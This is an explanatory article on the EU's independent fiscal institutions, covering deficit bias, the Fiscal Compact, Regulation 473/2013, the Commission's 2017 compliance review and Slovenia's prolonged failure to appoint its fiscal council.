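# EU-mandated national fiscal councils and the European Fiscal Board

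## What a fiscal council does and why the EU wanted one in every state

A fiscal council is an independent public body that assesses a government's budget forecasts, its tax and spending plans, and its compliance with fiscal rules, which are legal limits on deficits, debt or spending. EU law calls it an independent fiscal institution (IFI). A council publishes what it finds but cannot change a budget. Only a handful of EU countries had one before 2011. Between 2011 and 2013 the EU and a separate treaty among governments obliged every euro-area state to have one. By the count in the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) there are now 32, including a Polish council with a planned start in January 2026. (Five countries have two.)

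The case for fiscal councils is that elected governments tend to borrow too much and that, in a currency union, other member states pay for some of that borrowing.

### Deficit bias

Deficit bias is economists' term for governments' tendency to borrow too much. The usual evidence is the rise in debt between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. *What should fiscal councils do?* (Calmfors and Wren-Lewis, 2011) reports that gross government debt across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, went from around 40% of GDP to about 75% over that period. Rising debt alone does not prove a bias. In a standard model, a government hit by a bad shock should let its debt rise and leave it there, because a sharp temporary tax increase does more damage than a small permanent one. But shocks can be good or bad, and Calmfors (who sat on Sweden's fiscal council at the time) and Wren-Lewis see no reason to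 think that decades of them were mostly bad.

They consider six explanations for deficit bias. Voters may not know the state of the budget, or may believe that growth will pay for a tax cut. Politicians who could lose the next election care less about later years. Today's voters can leave the debt to people who cannot vote yet. A party that expects to lose can run up debt so that its successor has less to spend. Each ministry and lobby gets the whole benefit of its own programme but bears only a small part of the cost, which economists call the common-pool problem. And governments may try to push the economy beyond what it can sustain, though this explains inflation better than deficits. The common-pool explanation has strong empirical support, since several studies find larger deficits under fragmented coalitions. But it cannot fully explain the bias, because Britain had single-party government,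 strict fiscal rules and a dominant finance minister in Gordon Brown, and still showed an apparent deficit bias.

A council that publishes information can help if voters lack it. But if well-informed voters are knowingly passing costs on to future generations, reporting the size of those costs changes nothing, and Calmfors and Wren-Lewis concede that this case would call for a body with real decision-making power.

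### Forecast optimism

An over-optimistic growth forecast is probably the easiest form of the bias to show in numbers. In a hypothetical country with a GDP of €1,000 billion, no inflation, and government revenue equal to half of GDP, the finance ministry forecasts growth of 2%. It therefore expects a GDP of €1,020 billion and revenue of €510 billion, and plans to balance the budget by spending €510 billion. If growth turns out to be 1%, GDP is €1,010 billion and revenue is €505 billion. Pensions, salaries and contracts still cost €510 billion, so the government borrows €5 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP.

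Suppose the ministry plans three years ahead on the same forecast, and each year's budget shows no deficit when parliament votes on it. If growth is 1% every year and nobody corrects the spending, the deficit reaches 1.5% of GDP in the third year, and the three deficits together add about 3% of GDP to the debt, before interest.

The half-point effect is realistic. *What drives the responsiveness of the budget balance to the business cycle* (Mourre and Poissonnier, 2019) estimates that when GDP is 1% lower, the budget balance worsens by 0.5% of GDP on average in the EU, ranging from about 0.3% in Bulgaria to about 0.6% in France. Most of this effect comes from the spending side, because taxes shrink roughly in line with the economy while most spending does not.

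*Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (Jonung and Larch, 2004), a paper by two European Commission economists, compared official growth forecasts with outcomes in the four largest EU economies from 1987 to 2003. Italy's forecasts overstated underlying growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year and Germany's by about 0.5. France's were somewhat better, and the British Treasury's had no significant bias. Assuming that spending stays fixed within the year, the paper estimates that this optimism added 0.2–0.3% of GDP a year to deficits in Germany and Italy, and a little over 2% of GDP to their debt since the early 1990s. That is a substantial sum but not a large share of either country's debt, so optimism seems to account for some of the deficit bias but not most of it.

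A discussant's slides on the study, Economic Policy's *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (2013), accepted that official forecasts were too high but found the link from forecasts to deficits less persuasive, and asked why the sample had only four countries. Later work deals with the sample at least. Larch, Malzubris and Busse (2021), in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, used the plans that EU governments sent to Brussels between 1998 and 2019, and found that growth came in about 1 point below the forecast made three years earlier. The gap shrinks once they drop outliers such as the crash of 2008–09, though it stays sizeable in several countries. They also describe a less obvious effect: any present looks weak next to a sufficiently rosy future, so an optimistic forecast can serve as an argument for stimulus now. (All three worked for the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, the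 advisory body that the Commission set up in 2015.)

Jonung and Larch's working hypothesis about the motive is that an optimistic forecast lets a minister look successful, put off tax rises and keep election promises, then blame bad luck afterwards. Their data show that the forecasts are biased but don't establish whether the bias is intentional.

### How a council works without a veto

Governments could take control of the deficit away from politicians, as they did with interest rates when they made central banks independent, but no country has done so. *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (Debrun, Kinda and colleagues, 2013), a staff paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives two reasons. Taxes and spending move money between groups and generations, and people expect elected politicians to make such choices. The politicians who would have to give up the power also gain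 from the deficits. Fiscal councils can therefore only try to influence the politicians who decide. The paper defines a fiscal council as a permanent agency with a legal mandate to assess fiscal policy "publicly and independently from partisan influence".

The finance ministry typically sends its growth forecast to the council before it finishes the budget. The council's staff compare the forecast with their own and other forecasters' estimates, and question the ministry about its assumptions. The council then either endorses the forecast, which means formally accepting it as the basis for the budget, or publicly explains why it won't. In the example above, a council that expected growth of 1% would refuse to endorse a forecast of 2%. The ministry could then lower its forecast and find the missing €5 billion, or go to parliament with a published objection that the opposition and the press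 can quote. After the year ends, the council checks the result against the fiscal rules and publishes its findings.

Not every council does all of this. Among EU councils, 93% monitor fiscal rules and 82% assess forecasts, but only 25% prepare forecasts and 29% estimate what individual policies cost, according to *The next decade of the EU's economic governance framework*, a presentation by European Central Bank executive board member Lane (2026).

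A council's opinion puts pressure on a government because criticism can embarrass it and ultimately lose it votes. In *Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma and Debrun model a council that has no direct control over policy but still reduces deficits, because it helps voters understand fiscal policy, which gives politicians a reason to run it better. The finance minister can also use a critical opinion to resist colleagues who want more money.

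Kirsanova and colleagues, whose simulation Calmfors and Wren-Lewis summarise, compared this kind of pressure with a hard rule. The simulated government discounts the future at 6% a year while everyone else uses 4%, and after a single inflationary shock its debt keeps rising steadily without stabilising. Political pressure of the right strength brings the result close to the best available, whereas a strict debt target with a short deadline can do more harm than the impatience it corrects. The benefit of political pressure depends heavily on its strength, however, and no real council can set its influence that precisely.

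Calmfors and Wren-Lewis give three reasons to create an official council rather than rely on private economists to criticise budgets: a government finds it harder to ignore a body that it set up itself, an official council can have a fixed place in the budget calendar, and a formal post keeps academics at a task they would otherwise drop. They add that most of a council's influence comes from a reputation for impartial work, which takes years to build. A government can weaken or abolish a council before then. Hungary created a council in 2008. After it criticised the budget for optimistic assumptions and poor transparency, the government's side took away its secretariat and replaced the council with a weaker body, all within about two years. Canada's parliamentary budget office had its funds cut in 2009–10 after awkward reports on the economic outlook and the cost of the war in Afghanistan.

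### The councils that came first

Five EU countries had bodies of this kind well before the debt crisis, each for domestic reasons.

The Dutch Central Planning Bureau (CPB) dates from 1947. It makes the economic forecasts and estimates what policies would cost, but avoids recommending any of them. Dutch parties use its figures when they negotiate coalition agreements. It is formally part of the economics ministry and had about 170 staff in 2011. Denmark's Economic Council, founded in 1962, brings together unions, employers, the central bank and the government. Four independent academics run its work and, unlike the CPB, give advice. Germany's Council of Economic Experts, a panel of five academics, followed in 1963. It least resembles a fiscal council, because its remit does not single out fiscal policy from the many subjects it monitors. Belgium added a section on public borrowing to its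 High Council of Finance in 1989, and Austria set up a Government Debt Committee in 1997. Officials with budget expertise outnumbered academics on both, and both made recommendations that helped political parties reach a consensus. Belgium and Austria also had separate forecasting institutes, the Federal Planning Bureau and WIFO.

Three of these countries provided the best early evidence that independence helps. Jonung and Larch checked the independent forecasts that the Dutch, Belgian and Austrian governments used for their budgets and found no statistically significant bias in any of them. The legal basis seemed to matter little, since Belgium had a formal obligation to use the forecast and Austria only a gentleman's agreement. But these are just three smallish countries with a habit of coalition bargaining, and all three had wanted such a body. This evidence doesn't show whether a council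 works as well in a country that creates one because the EU requires it.

By early 2011, nine of the EU's 27 members had a fiscal council, according to Calmfors and Wren-Lewis's list. Several of these councils were only a few years old.

### Why one state's debt concerns the others

A country with its own currency bears most of the cost of its own overborrowing, through higher interest rates and a falling exchange rate. The euro changed that, and Jonung and Larch point out that no group of independent states had before handed monetary policy to a common authority while each kept its own right to tax and spend. A euro-area government in trouble cannot devalue or have its central bank print money. If lenders lose faith in it, the other states can lend to it or let it default, and a default would hurt their own banks, which hold its bonds, and raise borrowing costs for the next weak state. A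 government that expects a rescue also has less reason to be careful. This is the spillover argument for common fiscal rules. Ireland needed such a rescue in 2010, and in December it agreed with the EU and the IMF on financial aid and committed to set up a fiscal council as part of the agreement.

The EU already had rules on deficits and debt. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a government's deficit may not exceed 3% of GDP, and its debt must either be no more than 60% of GDP or be falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis looked at 177 cases before 2008 (one country in one year) and found that governments had broken at least one limit in 44 of them, even when any fall in debt counted as compliance. Tesche (2021) notes in *The European Fiscal Board* that breaches often went unpunished. In the best-known failure, on 25 November 2003, the EU's finance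 ministers in effect suspended the pact's procedures in a dispute over the budgets of Germany and France. Those ministers ran budgets of their own, and some could expect to face the same procedures next. Spillovers also do most of their damage in a crisis, which probably made it hard to treat a 3.5% deficit in a quiet year as urgent.

Better enforcement of the EU's fiscal rules would not have been enough, because Ireland and Spain were not among the states that broke them before 2008. Booms had raised both governments' revenue, and when the booms ended, their budgets fell into large deficits.

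### Structural balance and the medium-term objective

To see through a boom, EU officials use the structural balance: the budget balance with the effects of the business cycle and one-off measures removed. Mourre, Astarita and Princen (2014), in *Adjusting the budget balance for the business cycle*, set out the official method, which comes down to

$$\text{structural balance} = \frac{B}{Y} - \varepsilon \cdot OG - \text{one-offs}$$

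Here $B/Y$ is the actual balance as a share of GDP. $OG$ is the output gap, the percentage by which GDP is above or below the level the economy can sustain (its potential). $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the budget to the economic cycle, which was 0.5 in the earlier example.

Suppose a country has a balanced budget, but its GDP is 4% above potential and it has raised 0.5% of GDP from a one-off licence sale. Subtracting the 2% of GDP that the boom adds to the budget balance and the 0.5% from the sale gives a structural deficit of 2.5% of GDP, which the headline figure does not show.

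Nobody can observe potential output, however, and Mourre and colleagues acknowledge that estimates made at the time are uncertain. If officials in the middle of that boom think GDP is only 1% above potential, they will calculate a structural deficit of 1%. Estimates of potential output also depend on growth forecasts, so an optimistic ministry can make a boom look normal and its structural balance look healthy. The more refined measure therefore made an independent check on forecasts more valuable.

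Under the EU rules in force before 2024, each state had a medium-term objective, a structural balance that it had to reach and then keep. This was meant to hold its deficit well below the 3% limit in normal times. Portugal, France and Britain had all entered the crisis with deficits so close to the limit that they had no margin for a bad year.

### From Brussels to the capitals

Checks by a national council are less likely than checks by the Commission to be seen as a step towards running fiscal policy from Brussels, because council members address their own parliament, press and voters. Jonung and Larch expected many to raise that objection if every government adopted the Commission's forecasts. They thought it mistaken, since governments would still set their own budgets, but it was unlikely to go away. In 2010 a task force under Herman Van Rompuy, president of the European Council, backed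 national councils, and the finance ministers agreed to work out European standards for them.

To turn standards into duties, the EU and its members had several legal instruments, which bind governments in different ways:

- A treaty is an agreement between states and binds those that ratify it. Some or all EU members can also conclude one outside EU law.
- A regulation applies directly as law in the states that it covers, with no national act in between.
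- A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each state then writes the rules into its own law, a step known as transposition.
- A Commission decision is an act that the Commission adopts by itself. Member states had no veto over the one that created the European Fiscal Board, as Tesche stresses.

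## How the Fiscal Compact and the two-pack required national councils

Four texts, produced over about eighteen months, created the duty to have a fiscal council: a directive in November 2011, the treaty containing the Fiscal Compact in March 2012, the Commission's principles for that treaty in June 2012, and a regulation in May 2013. They overlap considerably but bind different groups of states, and the first two give little detail on what a council is. Fasone, in *Constitutional role of independent fiscal institutions in the eurozone*, counts the mandatory creation of these bodies among the most significant changes in the field and says that legal scholars and the public debate have mostly overlooked it.

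### The 2011 directive

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2011/85/EU* (2011) belonged to the six-pack, six laws with which the EU tightened its surveillance of budgets in response to the crisis. It bound all 27 member states of the time, inside and outside the euro, and gave them until 31 December 2013 to transpose it. (Article 8 exempted the United Kingdom from the articles on fiscal rules.)

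Article 5 required each state to have its own numerical fiscal rules to help it keep to the EU's deficit and debt limits and to its medium-term objective. Article 6 required each rule to define its target, the consequences of a breach, and how compliance would be monitored, based on "reliable and independent analysis". That analysis had to come from independent bodies or from bodies with functional autonomy, which could be part of another institution but could not take instructions in their work.

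The directive as first adopted, before the EU amended it in 2024, contained little else about fiscal councils. It set no test of independence and didn't require anyone to publish the analysis or any government to respond to it. A finance ministry could arguably have complied by pointing to a yearly chapter from the national audit office. The preamble even allowed the consequences of breaking a fiscal rule to be "simply reputational".

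The directive left the ministry in control of forecasts. Article 4 requires budget plans to use the most likely economic scenario or a more cautious one, and governments must explain any large difference from the Commission's forecast. The article also requires an unbiased, published evaluation of past forecasts, but does not specify who should carry it out. If the evaluation finds a significant bias that has lasted at least four consecutive years, the state must act. If the ministry in the earlier example overstated growth for a fourth year, the added debt would reach about 5% of GDP before the duty to act began.

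### The Fiscal Compact

In December 2011 EU leaders discussed changing the EU treaties so that EU law could underpin balanced-budget rules in every state. They failed to agree, and the governments that wanted such rules concluded their own treaty, according to the European Commission's *The Fiscal Compact* (2017). The Commission preferred EU law but accepted the separate treaty as an "emergency stopgap".

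Twenty-five of the 27 EU members signed the *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union* on 2 March 2012, and it entered into force on 1 January 2013. Title III of the treaty, the Fiscal Compact, binds every signatory that uses the euro, and the others only if they opt in. By 2017 it bound 22 states: the 19 euro members of the time plus Bulgaria, Denmark and Romania. Hungary, Poland and Sweden had signed the treaty but had not opted in to the Fiscal Compact.

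Article 3(1) requires the government's budget to be in balance or surplus, but a state complies if its structural balance is at its medium-term objective, which may be a deficit of up to 0.5% of GDP. The limit rises to 1% if the state's debt is significantly below 60% of GDP and its long-term risks are low. If a state departs significantly from its objective, or from the agreed path towards it, a correction mechanism must start automatically and oblige the government to correct the deviation within a defined period.

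Article 3(2) required states to write these rules into national law within a year, by 1 January 2014, through provisions "of binding force and permanent character, preferably constitutional", or in another way that guaranteed compliance in every budget. The article refers to fiscal councils only in a clause about the correction mechanism, which must follow common principles from the Commission that cover the role and independence of the national institutions monitoring compliance. The treaty therefore presupposes that such institutions will exist and leaves their design to the Commission.

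Enforcement under Article 8 is unusual because the Commission cannot sue. It reports on whether each state's law complies with Article 3(2), and if it finds a failure, one or more of the other governments must bring the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Because governments dislike suing each other, the *Minutes of the Signing of the Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance* (2012) name the plaintiffs in advance. The three states in the current group of EU presidencies must sue within three months of the Commission's report. A state drops out if it is in breach or already faces such a case, and if all three drop out, the previous group takes over. All the other bound states share any costs. A government may also sue on its own initiative, whatever the Commission has found.

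The Court's judgment is binding. If the losing state ignores it, another government can go back to the Court, which may impose a lump sum or penalty payment of up to 0.1% of the state's GDP. A euro-area state would pay the money to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, and any other state would pay it into the EU budget.

This procedure covers only the duty to have the right provisions in national law, so a state that has them cannot be penalised under Article 8 for running a large deficit. For the weaker states, access to the ESM was probably a stronger incentive than the fine, because a rescue would be worth far more than 0.1% of GDP. From 1 March 2013 a government could get new help from the fund only if it had ratified the treaty and, once the year for transposition had passed, complied with Article 3(2).

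### The seven common principles

The European Commission published *Common principles on national fiscal correction mechanisms*, a document of only a few pages, on 20 June 2012. The signatories' finance ministers endorsed it the next day.

Six of the seven principles concern the mechanism itself. Its legal basis must be strong enough that a government can't change it through an ordinary budget law (principle 1). It must rely closely on EU concepts, particularly that of a "significant deviation" (2), and start in circumstances that the law defines beforehand (3). It may use spending limits and must coordinate the levels of government (5). Any escape clause must match the EU's definition of exceptional circumstances and be temporary (6).

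Principle 4, the most substantive, covers the size and timing of the correction. The correction must stay within rules fixed in advance, and larger deviations must lead to larger corrections. A state that was at its objective should generally return to it in the following year or the year after. A state still moving towards its objective should generally keep its original deadline. The government must also adopt a corrective plan that binds the budgets it covers. The Commission wanted to end what it called the "moving-target syndrome", in which a government misses a target, sets an easier one and then claims to be on track.

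Principle 7 turned the treaty's subordinate clause into a job description for a fiscal council. The council has to publish three assessments:

- whether circumstances have arisen that should start the correction mechanism;
- whether the correction is going ahead in line with national rules and plans;
- whether circumstances justify starting, extending or ending the use of an escape clause.

The government must follow these assessments or explain publicly why it does not. The Commission intended this "comply or explain" rule to leave decisions with politicians while preventing governments from simply ignoring an assessment.

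National law must also protect the council with four safeguards. The council must have a basis in statute. It must take no instructions and be able to speak to the public in good time. Its members must be appointed for their experience and competence. It must have adequate resources and appropriate access to information.

Principle 7 sets no minimum staff or budget, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether resources are "adequate". It also sets no deadline for appointing members or for a government's explanation. States may build on existing institutions rather than create new ones.

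Kullas (2014), in *Fiscal Correction Mechanism (Communication)*, a brief for the think tank cep, found the principles appropriate to the problem but thought it unclear how far they are legally binding. He also noted that the treaty allows a state to put its correction mechanism below constitutional level, but that this is harder to do because the Commission insists that ordinary budget laws must not be able to change the mechanism.

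### Regulation 473/2013

The Commission had proposed the two-pack in November 2011, before the treaty existed, but the European Parliament and the finance ministers adopted it only in May 2013. One of its two regulations deals with states in serious financial difficulty. The other, Regulation 473/2013, applies to all euro-area states and contains the most explicit requirement to have a fiscal council. Under Article 5, member states "shall have in place independent bodies" that monitor compliance with their fiscal rules. They had until 31 October 2013 to comply.

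The regulation's definition of an independent body largely repeats the four safeguards of principle 7, but lists the freedom to communicate separately, making five. It is slightly stricter on instructions, which the body may not take from the budget authorities or from "any other public or private body". Article 5 also repeats the three public assessments, but adds that councils provide them "where appropriate". It omits "comply or explain", so a euro-area government's duty to answer its council rested on the common principles, and therefore on the treaty.

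The regulation's main addition is Article 4(4), which requires governments to base both their medium-term plans and their draft budgets on independent macroeconomic forecasts, meaning forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. The preamble, in EU Monitor's copy, cites the same concern about biased forecasts as the 2011 directive but draws a firmer conclusion. The same article sets deadlines of 30 April for medium-term plans, 15 October for the draft budget and 31 December for the final budget.

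A ministry could therefore no longer be the only judge of its growth forecast, but it could still decide alone what that forecast meant for the budget. The government only has to state whether an independent body produced or endorsed its revenue and spending forecasts, and it may lawfully say that none did. In the earlier example, a council would have to endorse the forecast of 2% growth before the budget could rest on it, but nobody outside the ministry would need to approve the estimate of €510 billion in revenue. The regulation also has no procedure for cases where a council refuses to endorse a forecast.

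States kept considerable freedom over the form of the council. The preamble allows a suitable unit of an existing institution to do the job if it has its own legal basis and specific monitoring tasks. Several bodies may also share the work if their tasks do not overlap, though this is "not the preferred option". According to the preamble, the regulation creates no new obligations about the fiscal rules themselves.

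Because a regulation is EU law, the Commission can itself take a state to the Court for breaking it, without waiting for three governments to sue. In this respect the two-pack was stronger than the treaty, though the treaty attracted more political attention. But the two-pack did not bind Bulgaria, Denmark or Romania, which were outside the euro.

### A correction, step by step

Suppose a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion, a medium-term objective of −0.5% of GDP and Portugal's rules on correction. Last year its structural balance was −1.0%. It planned to improve by half a point and reach its objective this year, but the outturn is −1.4%. The shortfall, in percentage points of GDP, is

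$$-0.5 - (-1.4) = 0.9$$

National correction mechanisms relied on the EU's test for whether a shortfall is significant. Under the 2011 amendment to the Stability and Growth Pact, in the version on EU Monitor, the threshold for the structural balance was 0.5% of GDP in a single year, or an average of 0.25% a year over two consecutive years. A second criterion was whether excess spending growth had worsened the balance by at least 0.5% of GDP, in one year or in total over two years. These thresholds were only part of an overall assessment, but a shortfall of 0.9 points is well above them.

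(The threshold for the structural balance formally covered only states that had not yet reached their objective, which is why the example starts at −1.0%. A state already at its objective faced a numerical threshold only for spending. The whole test belongs to the older rules, since a new regulation repealed the underlying one in April 2024, as EUR-Lex (2024) records.)

The council's first task is to publish its view on whether the deviation is significant. This takes judgement, because the outturn of −1.4% depends on an estimate of the output gap. If the ministry lowers its estimate of this year's gap by one percentage point, then with a budget sensitivity of 0.5 the structural balance becomes −0.9%. The shortfall shrinks to 0.4 points, below the single-year threshold, even though the government has not changed any tax or spending programme. The council can challenge such a revision if it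 has its own estimate of the output gap. Otherwise it has to accept the ministry's estimate or rely on the Commission's.

In Portugal and 14 other states, the correction mechanism starts automatically once the EU institutions find a significant deviation. The Commission first sends the country a warning. Within a month, the EU's finance ministers recommend measures, with a deadline of at most five months. In most of these countries, a finding by the national fiscal council does not start the mechanism, though the government must follow it or explain why not. In Belgium, Bulgaria and France, the mechanism starts once the council finds a significant deviation.

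The government might invoke the escape clause for exceptional circumstances, such as a severe recession or an event outside its control with a major effect on the budget. The council also has to assess publicly whether the clause applies. If the deficit grew because of a tax cut before an election, the council should report that it does not.

If it doesn't, the government must adopt a corrective plan. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission presented under Article 8 of the Treaty* (2017), Portuguese law requires the structural balance to return to its planned level within two years, with at least two-thirds of the correction in the first. Two-thirds of the 0.9-point gap is 0.6 points, so the structural balance has to improve from −1.4% to −0.8% in the first year and to −0.5% in the second. If GDP stays at €1,000 billion, that means about €6 billion of tax rises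 or spending cuts in the first year and €3 billion more in the second. The government can't rely on an economic recovery to close the gap, because the structural balance excludes the effects of the economic cycle.

After the first year, the council checks progress. Suppose the structural balance has reached only −1.1%, so the government has made half the required adjustment. The council publishes this finding, and the government either makes the remaining €3 billion adjustment or explains publicly why it won't. The national mechanism has no further sanction under the treaty, though the EU's own procedures can continue separately. Even a poor explanation meets the requirement, and only political pressure can penalize the government for giving one.

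The same shortfall would lead to different corrections elsewhere. Belgium, Finland, France, Italy and Luxembourg also allowed two years for the correction, but without Portugal's two-thirds rule. Austria, Denmark, Germany, Latvia and Spain required each new budget to meet the objective regardless of earlier deviations, so they would have to correct the full 0.9 points in one year. Austria, Germany and Latvia also kept a running account of past deviations, and once the total passed a threshold, later budgets had to do better than the objective to offset the added debt. The remaining 11 states mostly tied the size and timing of the correction to the EU's recommendations. Their national mechanisms therefore had little content of their own, even though the reform was meant to promote national ownership.

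### The Commission's check of 22 states

The Commission took three years to report on whether states had complied with Article 3(2). It sent a questionnaire after the January 2014 deadline, asked finance ministries to clarify points in July 2015, opened a formal consultation on the remaining problems in May 2016 and published its findings on 22 February 2017. It assessed the legal status of each state's provisions, the wording of the balanced-budget rule, the correction mechanism and the monitoring institution. No state failed, but only six passed without conditions or qualifications.

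| Verdict | States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Malta | National provisions as they stood |
| Compliant in light of clarifications or commitments | Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia | Formal assurances, often that the government would apply comply or explain or read its own law in line with the treaty |
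| Compliant subject to announced changes | Belgium, Greece, Luxembourg | Amendments that the governments had promised but not yet adopted |
| Compliant only "if and when" the state acts | Slovenia, Spain | Slovenia had appointed no council members; Spain had restricted its council's access to information |

Of the three promised amendments, Belgium's was to secure its council's autonomy and write the comply-or-explain principle into law, and Luxembourg's was to revise the powers of its courts. Greece had announced a much stronger rule than the treaty required, which would give its council something close to a veto. The government would be able to submit a budget to parliament only after the council had confirmed that the budget complied with the treaty.

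The requirement changed national institutions. All 22 states had named a body and given it a legal basis and a mandate to monitor the balanced-budget rule. Eleven had a stand-alone council in operation. Ten had attached theirs to a host institution or embedded it in one, such as the audit office in Finland, France and Lithuania, the central bank in Austria and Estonia, the parliament in Italy, and the national academy in Romania. Slovenia had passed a law for a stand-alone council but had nobody to run it.

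The safeguards also varied. Three laws set an annual sum for the council: €250,000 in Malta, €800,000 in Ireland and €6 million in Italy, where the council had a much broader mandate. Where laws capped the number of staff, the caps ranged from fewer than six in Cyprus and Slovenia to between 30 and 40 in Italy. Some versions of the comply-or-explain rule were weaker than others. Italian law required the government to explain itself only if the disagreement was significant and at least a third of the members of the relevant parliamentary committee asked for it, though the government then promised to do so without being asked.

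### Promises in place of law

The European Central Bank objected within months. The ECB's *The fiscal compact* (2017) notes that many countries had transposed the treaty only in part, despite the Commission's positive verdict. By its count, ten had not put an unconditional duty to comply or explain into law, and six had given only commitments on some aspect of the balanced-budget rule. The ECB argues that such commitments cannot be enforced and so are not an adequate substitute for legal provisions, and it calls the result "disappointing".

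The ECB's criticism is stronger on some points than others. It lists six countries whose legislation did not fully ensure the council's independence, but the European Commission's report names five of them (Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain) among the states whose legal basis expressly provides for independence, although Denmark does so only in the notes to its law. Belgium is the clear case, since it had no adequate provisions on independence. The complaint about comply or explain is better supported. The Commission's report confirms it for nine of the ten countries, the exception being Greece, where the report found the principle in national law.

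The Commission defended its approach with two arguments. The first was national ownership, meaning that governments were more likely to respect a system they had designed themselves. Its accompanying communication describes the treaty and the common principles as broad requirements that came out of compromise, and says they deliberately left states room to fit the rules to their own institutions. The second argument was that the treaty gave the Commission the task of checking legal provisions, and that how states applied them in practice was outside the scope of its report.

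Ownership is a good reason to accept a council inside an audit office in one country and a free-standing one in another. It is a much weaker reason to accept a promise where the treaty required binding and permanent provisions. A finance minister's assurance does not bind the next finance minister, and permanence was the point of Article 3(2). The argument about the remit seems to work against the Commission, because if its job was to examine provisions and leave practice aside, it should not have counted assurances about how a government would behave. The best legal defence is that the treaty also allows a state to "otherwise" guarantee respect for the rule, but it takes a generous reading to treat an unenforceable commitment as a guarantee.

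The problem is most serious in Denmark and France. In both countries, as in Cyprus, the Netherlands and Romania, it was not clear that later budget laws would have to respect the balanced-budget rule. The Commission accepted this because the governments had publicly committed themselves to respecting the rule and because a strong independent council could make up for weak enforcement by the courts. But no Danish law obliged the government to answer its council, and French law did so only for some of the council's assessments. Both governments had promised to respond where the law did not require it. The councils were therefore supposed to make up for a weakness in the law while their own influence over the government rested partly on a promise. Cyprus, the Netherlands and Romania did have comply or explain in their national provisions, so the Commission's reasoning works better for them.

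The Commission may also have been more willing to take governments at their word because a finding of failure would have obliged the three presidency states to sue another government within three months. In February 2017 these were the Netherlands, Slovakia and Malta, and the first two had themselves passed only because of commitments they had made. Neither of the Commission's documents gives this as a reason.

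The practical effect of the missing provisions is harder to judge. A government with a statutory duty to explain itself can still reject the council's advice, so turning a promise into law might change little when a finance minister is determined to ignore the council. But members of parliament can hold a minister to a statute more easily than to an assurance given to Brussels. Neither the Commission nor the ECB compared how often governments explained themselves under a legal duty and under a promise alone, so there is no direct evidence either way.

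The signatories had intended to move the substance of the treaty into EU law by 1 January 2018, which would have let the Commission enforce it directly. In 2017 the Commission proposed a directive to do this. In the text published on EU Monitor, the Commission cited its February report as showing that the provisions "have already been enacted into national laws", although the report's findings were much more qualified. The proposal was still going through the legislative process when the European Court of Auditors reviewed national budget frameworks in 2019.

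## Slovenia and Germany: an unfilled council and a very small one

According to the European Commission's 2017 report, only Germany, Italy, Slovenia and Spain wrote their Fiscal Compact budget rules into their constitutions, the legal form the treaty preferred. Yet Slovenia had no working fiscal council until more than three years after the EU deadline, and Germany runs its council with less than one full-time post. In 2017 the Commission judged Germany compliant without conditions and Slovenia compliant only on condition that it appoint council members.

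### Slovenia: a law without members

Slovenia amended Article 148 of its constitution in 2013 to require that the state budget balance over the medium term without borrowing, or show a surplus. The article leaves the details to a separate law, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the 90 members of the National Assembly, the same majority as a constitutional amendment.

Parliament passed that law, the Fiscal Rule Act, around mid-2015, about a year and a half after the treaty's deadline. It created a Fiscal Council with three part-time members. According to the Slovenia Times' *Fiscal Council on the Horizon*, the chair works at least half-time and the other two at most half-time, and all three serve five-year terms and can be reappointed once. The government nominates the members, and parliament must approve them by a two-thirds majority.

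A two-thirds requirement is meant to stop a government with an ordinary majority from filling the council with its allies, because appointments also need opposition votes. But the opposition can withhold those votes and prevent the council from being formed.

The first vote took place on 1 March 2016. Damjan Kozamernik, the nominee for chair, received 54 votes, and Marjan Senjur and Davorin Kračun received 53 each, according to IntelliNews' *Slovenia fails to form fiscal council*. They needed 60. Only the coalition parties had backed them, the Slovenian press agency STA reported in *Parliament rejects all three Fiscal Council nominees*, and that support was not enough. All three would have won under a simple majority. The government tried once more that year and failed again. At the end of December, Slovenia still had no council, according to STA's *Slovenia yet to appoint Fiscal Council*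 (2016).

Parliament had found a two-thirds majority for the law less than a year before the first vote. Agreeing to fiscal discipline in general seems to have been easier than agreeing on who would judge the next budget. An opposition can also ask for something in return when its votes are needed.

A package deal appears to have ended the deadlock. On 21 March 2017, 73 members of parliament voted for a council with Kračun as president and Tomaž Perše and Alenka Jerkič as members (STA, *National Assembly appoints Fiscal Council*). Parliament appointed them together with Constitutional Court judges in order to reach a two-thirds majority (STA, *Fiscal council finally formed*). Kračun had got 53 votes for an ordinary seat a year earlier and now got 73 for the presidency, so his qualifications can hardly have been the main obstacle.

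The council therefore could not have begun work before 21 March 2017, almost three years and five months after the deadline in Regulation 473/2013. Its first opinion on budget plans covered 2018 and 2019.

### What the Commission could do about the vacancy

The regulation was the Commission's strongest instrument. It bound Slovenia as a euro country, and it is hard to argue that a council is "in place" when the law describes one but it has no members. The Commission could have taken Slovenia to the Court of Justice on that ground. The treaty's route, a finding of failure followed by a suit from other governments, was slower. The Commission avoided such a finding by making its verdict conditional on the appointments.

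It also had milder instruments and used two of them. In its yearly recommendations on economic policy, it told Slovenia to improve its fiscal framework and explicitly mentioned the missing council. It then singled out the vacancy in its report of 22 February 2017, and parliament appointed the members 27 days later. The timing suggests that the report may have helped, but the deal over the judges is enough to explain the appointments.

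None of these instruments put pressure on the members of parliament who were blocking the council. The government had already nominated candidates twice. A court ruling, and eventually a fine, would have fallen on the state, not on those who withheld their votes. A court also cannot choose the council's members. Some of the opposition might even have welcomed a ruling against the government.

A fallback rule would probably have worked better than a larger penalty. For instance, if the central bank could name temporary members whenever parliament had not filled the seats within six months, delay would lose most of its bargaining value. The common principles did not require such a rule. Slovenia had a constitutional rule, a law and a list of nominees, but a minority in parliament could still block the mandate at the appointment stage.

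### The Fiscal Council and IMAD

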